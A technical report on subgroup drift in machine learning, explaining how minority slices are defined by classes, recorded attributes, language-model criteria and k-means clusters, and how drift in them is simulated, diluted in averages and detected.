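# Subgroup drift in minority slices: how rare groups are defined, shifted and tested in machine learning

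## Slices, embeddings and drift: the background

Subgroup drift is a change over time in the data that a machine learning model receives from one part of its population, while the data from everyone else stays the same. Suppose a hospital group replaces the scanner in one small clinic, so that images of that clinic's patients look slightly different. If the model is less accurate on the new images, it makes more errors on those patients, but its average accuracy hardly changes because they are few. To test whether a model has this weakness, and whether a monitoring system would detect it, researchers simulate the drift by selecting a small portion of a dataset and changing only that portion, then measure what happens.

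### Classifiers and embeddings

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions match the correct labels on a large set of examples. Accuracy is the share of examples the classifier labels correctly.

Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which compute their output in layers. The last layer gives each label a probability, and the most probable label becomes the prediction. The layer just before it produces the input's embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. The last layer uses only this embedding, so two inputs with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same probabilities. Distance between embeddings is therefore a rough measure of how similarly the network treats two inputs, though a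 pathologist might judge their similarity differently.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, take their embeddings from this second-to-last layer. Their system monitors a deployed model and picks a response when the data drift. Embeddings can also come from a different network, and the choice of network can change which groups are found. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a chest X-ray classifier using embeddings from CLIP, an existing network trained on general images and text. When they switched to a biomedical version of CLIP, some of the groups they found lined up with lung diseases, while none had with the original CLIP.

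### Slices and subgroups

A slice is the set of examples that an explicit rule picks out of a dataset. The rule can use recorded features. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of men with an income between $30,000 and $60,000 who live in New York, Ohio or Michigan. The rule can also use embeddings, for instance by grouping them with k-means clustering and taking one cluster as the slice. A slice's share, written p here and called support in some papers, is the fraction of examples that fall in it. A minority slice has a small share, about 15% or less in most of the tests discussed below.

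A subgroup is a meaningful part of the population that the model serves, such as one kind of tissue, one age band, or patients with a pacemaker. The slice that a rule selects may match no subgroup, or may include only part of one. Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and then divided the test images into 15 clusters. One of the two worst-performing clusters, which they labelled A10, was full of images with pacemakers. But it also included images without pacemakers and missed some that had them, so accuracy on A10 is not the same measure as accuracy on pacemaker patients.

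Conversely, a meaningful label can cover two very different subgroups. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A chest drain is the treatment for the condition, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, who were the ones in danger. The dataset had no label for drains, so a radiologist had to add it by hand.

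Even a performance gap between two recorded groups can be caused by something other than the attribute that defines them. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes another chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which men and women had in different proportions. Once researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally well on both sexes.

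### Three ways a subgroup can change

The whole population is a mixture, with a share p coming from the subgroup and 1 − p from everyone else. Three things can change: the share p, the subgroup's distribution of inputs, and the rule that links those inputs to correct labels.

The first kind of drift, prevalence shift, is a change in a slice's share of the data. Suppose a hospital opens a cardiac ward, and patients with pacemakers go from 5% of its X-rays to 15%. Each of those X-rays looks as it would have before, and the correct diagnosis is the same. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies changes of this kind under the name subpopulation shift.

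Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the labelling rule. Lamaakal and colleagues construct an example from microscope images of tissue, which the model classifies as tumour or no tumour. They alter the stain colour only in image patches that contain little tissue. This changes how those patches look but not whether they show a tumour.

In concept drift, the correct labels change for the same inputs. Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, give the example of a model that predicts income bracket from demographic facts in a census-style dataset. They imagine that the gender pay gap narrows, so that women under 36 in the private sector, about 10% of the population, start to earn more. The model's inputs for these women do not change, but its predictions for them, which were nearly perfect, are now often wrong.

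These are easy to confuse in pooled data. If pacemaker patients become more common, the overall mix of images changes too, and a monitor that compares all of last month's images with all of this month's will register a change in inputs. One has to look inside the subgroup to see that nothing there has moved. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, do this with a decomposition. Let ℓ be the model's loss, a measure of its error, and let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be the average loss at input x under the old and the new labelling rule. Then for a subgroup A,

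E₁[ℓ | A] − E₀[ℓ | A] = (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A],

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and the new data. The term in round brackets is the damage from covariate shift: new inputs, scored by the old rule. The last term is the damage from concept drift, which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift. They point out that the people hit by one may not be the people hit by the other, and that the two may need different repairs.

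A minority-slice test normally creates covariate shift inside the slice. In the main version that Lamaakal and colleagues describe, the slice makes up 15% of the data, and a transformation alters its inputs but leaves every label unchanged. Their general recipe also allows the slice's labels to be changed. Keeping the labels is convenient because the researcher can score the model on the altered inputs without relabeling them. One exception is *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024), which generates artificial loan applications and creates concept drift by switching the approval rule for one subgroup.

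The vocabulary is a little untidy. Lamaakal and colleagues list "subgroup" as a type of drift next to "covariate" and "concept", although what they call subgroup drift is a local covariate shift. It is cleaner to describe what changed separately from which groups it changed for.

### How an average dilutes a local failure

Take a classifier that is right 90% of the time, both on a slice with 15% of the data and on the rest. The slice's inputs then change, and accuracy there falls to 70%. The rest stays at 90%. Overall accuracy is now

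0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 70% = 87%.

A 20-point fall in accuracy within the slice lowers overall accuracy by 3 points. In general, if the slice's share p stays constant and accuracy outside the slice doesn't change, overall accuracy falls by p times the fall inside the slice.

Counting errors makes the same event look more serious. Of 1,000 examples, 150 belong to the slice. The model used to get 15 of those wrong and now gets 45 wrong, while its errors on the other 850 remain at 85. The error rate in the slice has tripled, and the slice now accounts for about 35% of all errors, though it is only 15% of the data.

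A slice with share p of the data can lower overall accuracy by at most p, however badly the model does on it, so smaller slices can affect overall accuracy less. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues show a case close to this limit, in which accuracy on a subgroup with 2% of their data falls to zero and overall accuracy drops by about 2%.

The formula cannot be used to work out a subgroup's change in accuracy from the overall change alone. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. If the whole difference came from a tenth of the patients, accuracy for those patients would be 20 points lower, even though few people would worry about an overall difference of 2 points. The loss could be even larger if the model had improved for other patients.

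Overall accuracy can also fall when the model gets no worse on any group. Suppose that after the shift in the running example, the slice doubles from 15% to 30% of the data while its accuracy stays at 70%. Overall accuracy falls again, from 87% to 84%, this time only because of prevalence shift.

### Worst-group accuracy

The usual remedy is to report the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest. For a list of groups G,

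worst-group accuracy = min over g in G of P(prediction is correct | the example is in group g).

In the running example, this number falls from 90% to 70% if the list includes the slice. The table shows the same model's score on the same post-shift data under four different lists. The last row assumes that the slice's 70% is the average of two halves, one at 50% and one at 90%.

| Groups on the list | Accuracy in each | Worst-group accuracy |
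|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset as one group | 87% | 87% |
| Two equal halves, with the slice entirely in one | 84%, 90% | 84% |
| The slice and the rest | 70%, 90% | 70% |
| Two halves of the slice, and the rest | 50%, 90%, 90% | 50% |

Bissoto and colleagues found a difference of this sort in real data. Their classifier's lowest accuracy was 0.80 across groups defined by recorded information, such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, and 0.61 across the clusters. However, their clustering method used the classifier's predictions as well as the embeddings. The classifier labelled almost every image in the 0.61 cluster as positive, so the method had partly sorted the images by prediction, which makes a large gap easier to find.

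Worst-group accuracy also tends to fall as groups are added, for a purely statistical reason. Each group's measured accuracy is partly luck, especially when the group is small, and the lowest score tends to come from an unlucky group. A worst-group accuracy of 70% is therefore harder to reach over forty groups than over four. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a paper on image benchmarks, describes this expected drop and suggests using several of the worst groups instead of only the worst one. Lamaakal and colleagues define the measure for demographic groups, domains or discovered clusters, and there is no reason to expect the three to give the same result.

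### How the subject developed

Drift monitoring is the older of the two fields this report draws on. Lamaakal and colleagues trace it to E. S. Page's 1954 work on continuous inspection and David Hinkley's 1970 work on change points. In 2004 João Gama and colleagues published a detector that tracks a model's error rate and raises an alarm when the rate climbs too far. All of this work dealt with a single stream and one overall rate.

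Concern about hidden subgroups developed separately, mostly among people who study fairness and medical imaging, and grew faster from around 2020. The pneumothorax study appeared in September 2019. Two months later, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) released *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, which did much to establish worst-group accuracy as a measure. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They knew which combinations to check because they had created the correlation themselves. In 2023, Yang and colleagues described worst-group accuracy as the field's gold standard.

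That work compared groups at a single moment, while drift monitoring tracked changes over time, usually for everyone at once. The two were slow to be combined, and in 2024 Giobergia and de Alfaro still called the detection of local drift underexplored. Singh and colleagues followed in 2025 with tests for subgroups that suffer an unusually large decline. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) now list performance within important slices among the things teams monitor. They also found that only nine of the 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool evaluated it in live production, so most of what is known about how monitors behave comes from constructed tests.

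### A complete test

A minority-slice test starts with a rule that defines the slice, such as one object category or one cluster of embeddings, and a record of the slice's share of the data. The researcher then feeds the classifier a stream of examples. From a chosen moment on, the researcher applies a transformation of known strength, such as a blur or a change of colour, to every example in the slice before feeding it in, and leaves all other examples and all labels unchanged. A monitor compares a current window, the latest batch of inputs, with a reference window from normal conditions. It typically uses no labels, only a statistic such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. Lamaakal and colleagues use 2,048 inputs for the reference window and 256 for the current one, so a slice with a 15% share contributes only about 38 inputs to each current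 window. Finally, the researcher uses the labels to compute accuracy inside the slice, outside it and overall, before and after the change, and notes whether the monitor raised an alarm and how long it took. The alarm and the accuracy need separate records because a monitor may react to a change of colour that doesn't affect accuracy, or raise no alarm while accuracy in the slice drops from 90% to 70%.

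## Defining slices by fixed classes or recorded attributes

The simplest rules for defining a slice use information that comes with the dataset, either class labels or recorded facts about each example, such as a patient's age or the camera that took a photograph. The researcher knows which examples belong to the slice before running any model, and anyone with the same dataset can rebuild it exactly.

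### Slices made of whole classes

To define a slice by class, the researcher picks a set of classes C, and an image belongs to the slice if its correct label is in C. The slice's share is then a matter of counting. If class c has n_c of the dataset's N images,

p = (sum of n_c over all c in C) / N.

When a dataset has a few equal classes, a slice made of whole classes can have only a few possible sizes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs, has 60,000 images in 10 classes of 6,000 each (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so a slice can be 10% or 20% of the data but not 15%.

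Datasets with many classes have the opposite problem. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, which has 569,010 images of 345 object categories in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. If a test uses all 345 categories, each averages about 0.3% of the images. The table converts these shares into images per window of 256 inputs.

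| Slice | Share | Average number of images in a window of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 10% | 25.6 |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | 20% | 51.2 |
| One average DomainNet category | 0.29% | 0.74 |
| 52 average DomainNet categories | 15.1% | 38.6 |

If images arrive at random, a window of 256 images that averages 0.74 from the slice has a (1 − 1/345)^256 chance, or about 48%, of containing none. No monitor could detect the drift from such a window, because none of its images has changed. DomainNet's categories also vary in size, except among the quick drawings, where each has 500 images, so picking a category at random for each run also makes the slice's share random. Lamaakal and colleagues do this on DomainNet and use two fixed classes on CIFAR-10, yet they state a share of 15%, which neither rule produces on the full dataset.

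A researcher who wants a different share has to resample. To make one CIFAR-10 class 15% of a stream, they can keep all 6,000 of its images and only 34,000 of the other 54,000. To make it 2%, they can keep about 1,100 of its images and all the others. If the researcher thins out the class only in the test stream, the model has still learned from the full set of training images, and the class is rare only in deployment. Thinning out the training data as well leaves the model fewer examples of the class to learn from.

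Without resampling, a CIFAR-10 slice is a minority only in a weak sense. A slice of two classes makes up 20% of the data, but the training set contains as many images of each as of any other class. A test on this slice can measure how much a local failure changes the average, but it gives little evidence about performance on kinds of image that were very rare in training.

Accuracy on a one-class slice can also mislead, because it is only the share of that class's images that the model classifies correctly. A model that labelled every image a cat would score 100% on a slice of cats. If blurring makes a model more likely to predict "cat", its accuracy will stay high on a slice of cats but fall on a slice of cars.

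### Rare classes and difficult classes

Classes differ in difficulty even when they are the same size. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 100% accuracy on its best class and 16% on its worst when trained on the roughly balanced ImageNet dataset. They also found that images from the difficult classes are more spread out in the embedding space. On CIFAR-10 the lowest accuracies are for cats and dogs, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) conjectures that this is because the two look so alike. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) calls such differences "hardness imbalance" to distinguish them from differences in the amount of data.

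This makes the results of a class-based test hard to interpret. Suppose cats are 10% of the data, and a researcher blurs only the cats. Accuracy on cats falls from 70% to 50%. The fall may have nothing to do with how rare cats are. Blurred cats may look like dogs, and the model might confuse them just as often if half the images were cats.

Choosing a class of average difficulty does not reliably solve this problem, because difficulty depends on the model. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a small network trained on the broad categories of CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with more classes, was nearly perfect at telling flowers from aquatic mammals but much worse on some other pairs. The paper argues that we can't always predict what will be difficult for a model, and that human intuition may be a poor guide.

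A better design changes the share of one class while keeping everything else the same, then repeats the test with an easier or harder class. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) used a similar design to study differential privacy, a way of training that adds noise so that a model reveals little about any single training example. The researchers made cars the under-represented class. At their 50% and 25% settings, private and ordinary models with the same overall accuracy did equally well on cars, and only at the 10% setting did the private models do much worse. For two classes of different difficulty, the gap appeared at different levels of under-representation. A drift test could copy this by blurring cats at shares of 10%, 5% and 2%, then doing the same with cars.

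### Combinations of recorded attributes

Recorded attributes allow much finer slices than classes do. In DriftInspector, the monitoring system of Giobergia and de Alfaro, each example has a list of attribute-value pairs, such as "sex = female" or "hair = blonde". A subgroup is defined by a set of these pairs and contains every example that has all of them. Detailed values such as exact times must first be grouped into coarser categories such as months, because hardly any two photographs share the same second.

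Subgroups defined by recorded attributes overlap. A blonde woman belongs to "female", "blonde" and "female and blonde". An example with m recorded attributes belongs to 2^m subgroups, including the one with no conditions, which contains everybody. The Adult census dataset has 14 attributes, so each person in it belongs to 16,384 subgroups.

Most combinations describe very few people, so DriftInspector keeps only those that reach a minimum share of the training data. Standard algorithms can find these without trying every combination, because adding a condition never makes a slice larger. If women in one occupation fall below the minimum, the algorithm can skip every narrower group of those women. A 1% minimum still leaves 192,099 subgroups on Adult, almost four times the number of people in the dataset (48,842), and 26,597 on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 annotated photographs of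 faces.

The system checks membership in many subgroups at once with one large matrix multiplication. It gives each subgroup's conditions equal weights that add up to 1, then rounds each example's total down. An example that meets two of three conditions scores 2/3, which rounds down to 0, while one that meets all three scores 1.

Because subgroups overlap, a researcher can't change one without changing others. Giobergia and de Alfaro blurred the 7.5% of test images that had all four of the labels "big lips", "lipstick", "wavy hair" and "young". This definition doesn't mention sex, but 99.78% of the images in the slice were also labelled "woman", so the blurring changed part of the larger subgroup of women too.

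### Random slices of a chosen size

Recorded attributes can also produce slices of many different sizes. Giobergia and colleagues needed these in their artificial loan applications to find out how small a drifting subgroup could be before standard detectors missed it. Their procedure starts with the whole population and repeatedly draws a random range of a random attribute, keeping this condition only if it brings the slice's share of the population closer to the target. It stops once the share is within a set tolerance of the target, or after a maximum number of attempts. When they checked the method, they set these limits to one percentage point and 1,000 attempts.

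The share is easy to calculate because the program that generates the data draws most attributes uniformly and independently. If an attribute runs from a to b, a range from c to d covers (d − c)/(b − a) of the population, and the shares of separate conditions multiply. One of their slices had a target of 5%. Taking its conditions in the order listed:

| Condition | Fraction of people who meet it | Share of the slice so far |
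|---|---|---|
| Three of the five education levels | 3/5 | 60% |
| One of the nine zip codes | 1/9 | 6.67% |
| Age from 29 to 77, out of 20 to 80 | 49/61 | 5.36% |

After two conditions, the slice is still 1.67 percentage points too large. Adding the age range brings it within one point of the target, and the procedure stops. In a sample of 10,000 applications, the slice's actual share was 5.52%, which differs from the expected share by an ordinary amount of sampling variation.

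The procedure cannot correct an overshoot. Suppose the target is 10%, the current share is 30%, and the next condition keeps only a tenth of those people. The procedure accepts the condition because the new share, 3%, is closer to the target than 30% was. Every further condition then makes the match worse. This probably explains many of the 17% of attempts that never came within the tolerance.

A tolerance of one percentage point is also very loose for small slices. With a target of 1%, slices of 0.1% and 2% would both pass, although the second is twenty times larger. Plots of results against slice size should therefore use the measured share, not the target. Multiplying attribute shares to get a slice's size works only when the attributes are independent, which is why Giobergia and colleagues left out commission and house value, which depend on other attributes. In real data, where wearing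 lipstick is correlated with sex, one has to count the examples in each slice.

### Criteria written in words

None of these methods helps if nobody recorded the attribute that matters. For example, a radiologist had to label the chest drains by hand. For text, it takes less work to describe the slice in words and use a language model to pick out the examples that fit.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, built a slicing tool called SemSlicer. They imagine a developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier flags harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss related comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. In their own set of hotel reviews, the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. A longer list of phrases, which they wrote after reading 30% of those reviews, found 65%.

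SemSlicer turns a user's criterion, such as "Muslim", into a yes-or-no question. A strong model, GPT-4 in this study, can label eight sample texts to accompany the question. A smaller, cheaper model then applies the question to every text in the dataset, and the texts labeled "yes" form the slice. For 6,000 comments, this cost at most $9.56 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

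Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 26 slices whose members were already known. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected texts that belong in the slice) with recall (the share of the slice's members that the tool selected). The best automatic version averaged 71.6%, and a version in which a person helped write the question averaged 75.9%. These results are for 2024 models, so newer ones may well do better.

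The automatic version did worse on rare slices. It averaged 85.4% on HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test sentences where each slice had 12% to 15% of the data, but only 56.8% on CivilComments, a set of real online comments where the slices had 0.5% to 2.9%. Real comments are probably harder to judge than test sentences, but small slices would cause trouble anyway. If 30 comments out of 6,000 belong to a slice, and the model wrongly assigns just 1% of the others to it, about 60 comments are added that don't belong, so two thirds of the resulting slice is wrong even if the model finds all 30 true members.

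Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were errors by the human annotators. Yang and colleagues looked at 40 comments that SemSlicer had included but the annotators had left out, and judged that 24 of them belonged. For instance, the human-labelled slice on Christians was missing some comments about scripture or church.

Comments wrongly included in a weak slice make the classifier look more accurate on that slice than it is. The toxicity classifier was right on 93.5% of CivilComments overall. On comments about gay people, it was right 82.8% of the time when human labels defined the slice and 87.8% when SemSlicer did. The gap from overall accuracy therefore shrank from about 11 points to 6, though it was still noticeable. Across the four datasets, seven slices had significantly low accuracy by the human labels, and so did SemSlicer's versions of all seven. One other slice had significantly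 low accuracy only in SemSlicer's version.

Slices of this kind are also less reproducible than slices based on recorded labels. The final step always gives the same answers to the same question, but changing the question's wording can change them. When Yang and colleagues had a model write the questions, and repeated this five times, the F1 score for a single slice varied by up to 14 points. Researchers who want others to be able to repeat a test should publish the exact question and preferably the list of selected examples.

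The CivilComments slices also suggest who a minimum share like DriftInspector's would leave out. The annotators recorded 23 attributes of the people mentioned in the comments, and Yang and colleagues used the eight most common. Only five of those reached 1% in their sample, so a 1% minimum would have removed the slices on gay, Jewish and Black people, as well as the 15 less common attributes. The classifier was significantly less accurate than average on two of those three slices, the ones on gay and Black people.

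Giobergia and de Alfaro set a minimum share because a change in a well-represented subgroup has practical relevance. Their example of a poorly represented subgroup is men between 100 and 120 inches tall, which may have no members. This is a good reason to drop empty slices but a weak reason to drop a slice with 0.9% of the data. A minimum number of examples would make more sense than a minimum share, because 0.5% of 6,000 comments is only 30, too few for a precise accuracy figure, while 0.5% of a million is 5,000, which is enough.

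Another limitation of written criteria is that somebody has to think of them. Yang and colleagues worked with a researcher who first asked for texts about gender. Many of the texts in that slice merely contained a gendered pronoun, and the researcher realised only after reading them that the interesting texts were about power imbalance. Similarly, a hospital would have to suspect that pacemakers were a problem before asking a model to pick out every X-ray report that mentions one.

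## Defining slices by k-means clusters in an embedding space

With clustering, researchers don't have to define the slice in advance. Lamaakal and colleagues describe clustering the embeddings of tissue patches and altering only the patches in a minority cluster. The drawback is that the slice depends on factors unrelated to tissue or patients, such as the number of clusters the researcher chose.

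### From embeddings to a frozen rule

The researcher first runs every example in a reference dataset through a network and saves the embeddings. These often need rescaling, because k-means works only with distances. If one coordinate runs from 0 to 1,000 and the others run from 0 to 1, that one coordinate will decide almost every cluster. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation solves this. Another option is to stretch or shrink every embedding to length 1, as *JE-IRT* (2025) does with embeddings of exam questions. For two such embeddings u and v,

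‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them, so k-means then groups examples by direction alone.

Some researchers also compress the embeddings to a few coordinates, often with UMAP, a popular tool designed to keep neighbouring points together. UMAP is also partly random. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, clusters its findings after applying UMAP. Three runs that differed only in UMAP's random seed gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters.

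K-means divides the embeddings into k clusters S₁, …, S_k so that the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster is as small as possible:

minimise Σⱼ Σ_(x in Sⱼ) ‖x − μⱼ‖²,

where μⱼ is the mean of the points in cluster Sⱼ. Trying every possible division would take far too long. The standard algorithm, which He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, sets out together with its main weakness, starts from k initial centres and alternates two steps:

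1. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can raise the total, and the algorithm stops when no point changes cluster. The resulting division may not be the best possible.

The researcher then picks a small cluster, records its share of the data and saves all k centres. To place a new example, they compute its embedding, apply the same scaling and find the nearest saved centre. The example belongs to the slice if that centre is the chosen cluster's. This rule is as explicit as "women under 36", but nobody can tell who it covers by reading it.

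The network has to stay fixed along with the centres. Lamaakal and colleagues take embeddings from the current version of the deployed model, and their system can retrain that model during a run. After retraining, the same image has a different embedding, so its distance to an old centre no longer shows whether it belongs to the slice. A tester should therefore keep a copy of the original network solely for deciding which images are in the slice.

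### Why k-means tends to miss small groups

The objective favours clusters of similar size. With two clusters of N₁ and N₂ points, minimising the total squared distance is the same as maximising

N₁ N₂ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖².

For 100 points, the product of the cluster sizes, N₁N₂, is 2,500 for an even split and 900 for a 90–10 split. The uneven split can therefore score better on the k-means objective only if its centres are much further apart.

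Researchers have known about this tendency since at least 2006, when Xiong, Wu and Chen examined how the true sizes of clusters affect k-means results in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*. Wu, Chen and colleagues named it the "uniform effect" in *External validation measures for K-means clustering*. *Exploring the uniform effect of FCM clustering* also found it in fuzzy c-means, a variant of k-means that lets a point belong partly to several clusters.

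For example, suppose 90 majority points are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on a line, and 10 minority points all sit at 12. With k = 2, the natural division puts the minority in a cluster of its own. Points spread evenly over a length L have a variance of L²/12, so the majority then contributes 90 × 100/12 = 750 to the sum of squared distances that k-means minimizes, and the minority contributes nothing. Cutting the majority at about 5.9 instead reduces the sum to about 335, with about 53 majority points in the lower cluster and the other 37 grouped with the whole minority in the upper one.

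| k | Cost with the minority alone | Lowest cost with the minority merged | Minority's share of its cluster in the cheaper division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | about 335 | 21% |
| 3 | 187.5 | about 160 | 37% |
| 4 | 83.3 | more than 83.3 | 100% |

At k = 2, the algorithm moves away from the natural division between majority and minority even if the researcher starts it there. The majority's centre would be at 5 and the minority's at 12, so every majority point above the midpoint of 8.5 would join the minority's cluster at the next step. At k = 4, the nearest majority centre is at 8.33, which puts the midpoint at 10.17, beyond the last majority point, so the minority keeps its own cluster.

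A small group can still get its own cluster if it is far enough from the rest of the data, but the distance has to be large. With k = 2, the minority would have to sit at about 16.6 instead of 12 before isolating it gave the lower within-cluster sum of squares.

Raising k to 10 gives the minority its own cluster, but it also splits the majority into nine clusters of 10 points each. Because all ten clusters are the same size, a researcher who picks "a small cluster" will probably pick an arbitrary piece of the majority. More generally, k determines the average cluster size, which is 14% of the data at k = 7 and 2% at k = 50, whether or not the data contain a rare group. A slice with a 15% share may therefore be a minority only because the researcher chose k = 7.

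This makes it important to report k, but Lamaakal and colleagues don't. They also don't explain how a cluster could be made to hold 15% of the data, and their two descriptions of the slices conflict on whether the cluster is in the tissue images or in DomainNet.

One way to reduce the uniform effect is to use more clusters than there are groups and then merge some of them. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) illustrates this with three groups of unequal size. K-means with k = 3 fails to recover them. With k = 6, it finds the two smaller groups and splits the large one into four pieces, which a second step can merge. In *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for data streams, starting with many small clusters and merging those connected by a dense run of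 points.

He changes the objective instead, so that the points around one centre push other centres away. Large clusters push harder because they contain more points, which stops several centres from crowding into the majority. On 20 datasets, this method did about as well as the alternatives when the groups were balanced and much better when they were not. A tester who prefers ordinary k-means can choose a large k, but should check a cluster's contents before calling it a minority.

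### Stability across runs

A common way to choose k is to cluster the data repeatedly, with resampled data or new random starts, and keep the k whose results vary least. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) surveys the theory behind this method. The method is a poor guide for rare groups because k-means can produce the same wrong clusters every time. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives the example of three clusters, one on the left and two on the right. With k = 2, k-means always separates the left cluster from the two on the right. The same happens with the points on a line. K-means with k = 2 puts the boundary near 5.9 and merges the minority with other points, whichever two different data points it starts from.

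At larger k, the random start matters more. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) explains that when the true clusters are well separated, the result depends essentially on how many initial centres fall in each. A rare group often gets none. If a researcher draws ten initial centres at random from the data, a group with a 5% share has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being missed. Running the algorithm many times and keeping the run with the lowest total protects against an unlucky start, but not against the uniform effect, because in the example with k = 2 the run with the lowest total merges the minority.

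*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) measured how much the random start of k-means can affect which cluster new examples are assigned to. It ran k-means with k = 4 from 50 random starts on data from one family of language models, then assigned 251 examples from a different model to the resulting clusters. The largest share of the new examples landed in the same cluster as in the main analysis in 42 of the 50 runs.

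Retraining a model can also change the clusters made from its embeddings. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) fitted mixture models, a relative of k-means, to embeddings of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. As the number of clusters rose from 5 to 60, the clusters became extremely sensitive to the random start, even on identical data. Clusterings based on three separately trained networks agreed with each other even less.

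The usual measure of agreement between two clusterings is the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of examples that both clusterings put together or keep apart. It equals 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones. The three UMAP seeds in *One note in three* gave a mean of 0.727. But the index can be high even when a minority slice has disappeared. Suppose one run divides 1,000 examples into five clusters of 190 and one of 50, and a second run merges the small cluster into one of the others. The index is still 0.94. It is better to compare the slice itself, by dividing the number of examples in both versions of the slice by the number in either. Here that gives 50/240, or 21%.

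Other summary scores can hide the same problem. *JE-IRT* tried values of k from 37 to 87, with ten seeds each, and found that agreement with the questions' subject labels hardly varied between seeds. This score compares each run with the labels, so it doesn't show whether two runs grouped the same questions together. The clusters were also poorly separated at every k, which means a slight movement of a boundary can put many examples in a different cluster.

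Reasonable settings can divide even fairly large groups differently. *One note in three* tried 24 combinations of settings and got between 17 and 54 clusters. A group of 111 findings about allergies and medication stayed whole in only one combination. The comparison script had a target of 6 to 16 clusters, written down before anyone read the clusters' contents, and none of the 24 combinations met it. Setting a target in advance is still good practice, because otherwise a researcher can keep adjusting k until a cluster with an interesting failure turns up. A cautious tester would also repeat the whole drift test with several values of k and several seeds.

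### Choosing the embedding

The tested model's own embeddings are the obvious choice for finding which inputs it treats alike, but they can hide a subgroup. A classifier that has learned to ignore pacemakers may give nearly identical embeddings to X-rays with and without them, so clustering cannot separate the two groups. Embeddings from a general image-text network such as CLIP might separate them easily, but may also produce clusters based on details that don't affect the classifier.

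If a drift test uses the same embeddings to define the slice and to monitor for drift, the drifting examples start out as a compact group in the space where the monitor measures change. This may make the drift easier to detect than the same change in a real subgroup whose members are scattered. Using a different network for the monitor would avoid this advantage.

It is possible to combine the two sources. Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, take a text's embedding z from a general language network and the classifier's prediction vector p, scale both to length 1, and join them as [z, αp]. The squared distance between examples i and j is then

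‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + α² ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖².

A larger α puts more weight on whether the classifier treats the two texts alike, while α = 0 counts only their meaning. Rao and colleagues link each example to its nearest neighbours and find groups in the network with a community-detection algorithm instead of k-means. They repeat this as training proceeds and use a language model to write extra training examples for the labels that each group lacks. Slices that change with the model are useful for repairing it, because its weak points change too. In a drift test they would be a problem, since accuracy could change between two rounds only because the slice had changed.

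A general network's embeddings tend to reflect the most prominent object in a picture. Clustering photographs of dogs may therefore sort them by breed when the researcher wants to know about snow or darkness. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, deal with this by subtraction. If e(x) is the embedding of a photograph x and ē(c) is the average embedding of its class, they cluster

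r(x) = e(x) − ē(c).

The average for a breed mostly represents the dog, so what remains should mostly represent the surroundings. A language model then describes each cluster in a few words, such as "furniture" or "indoors".

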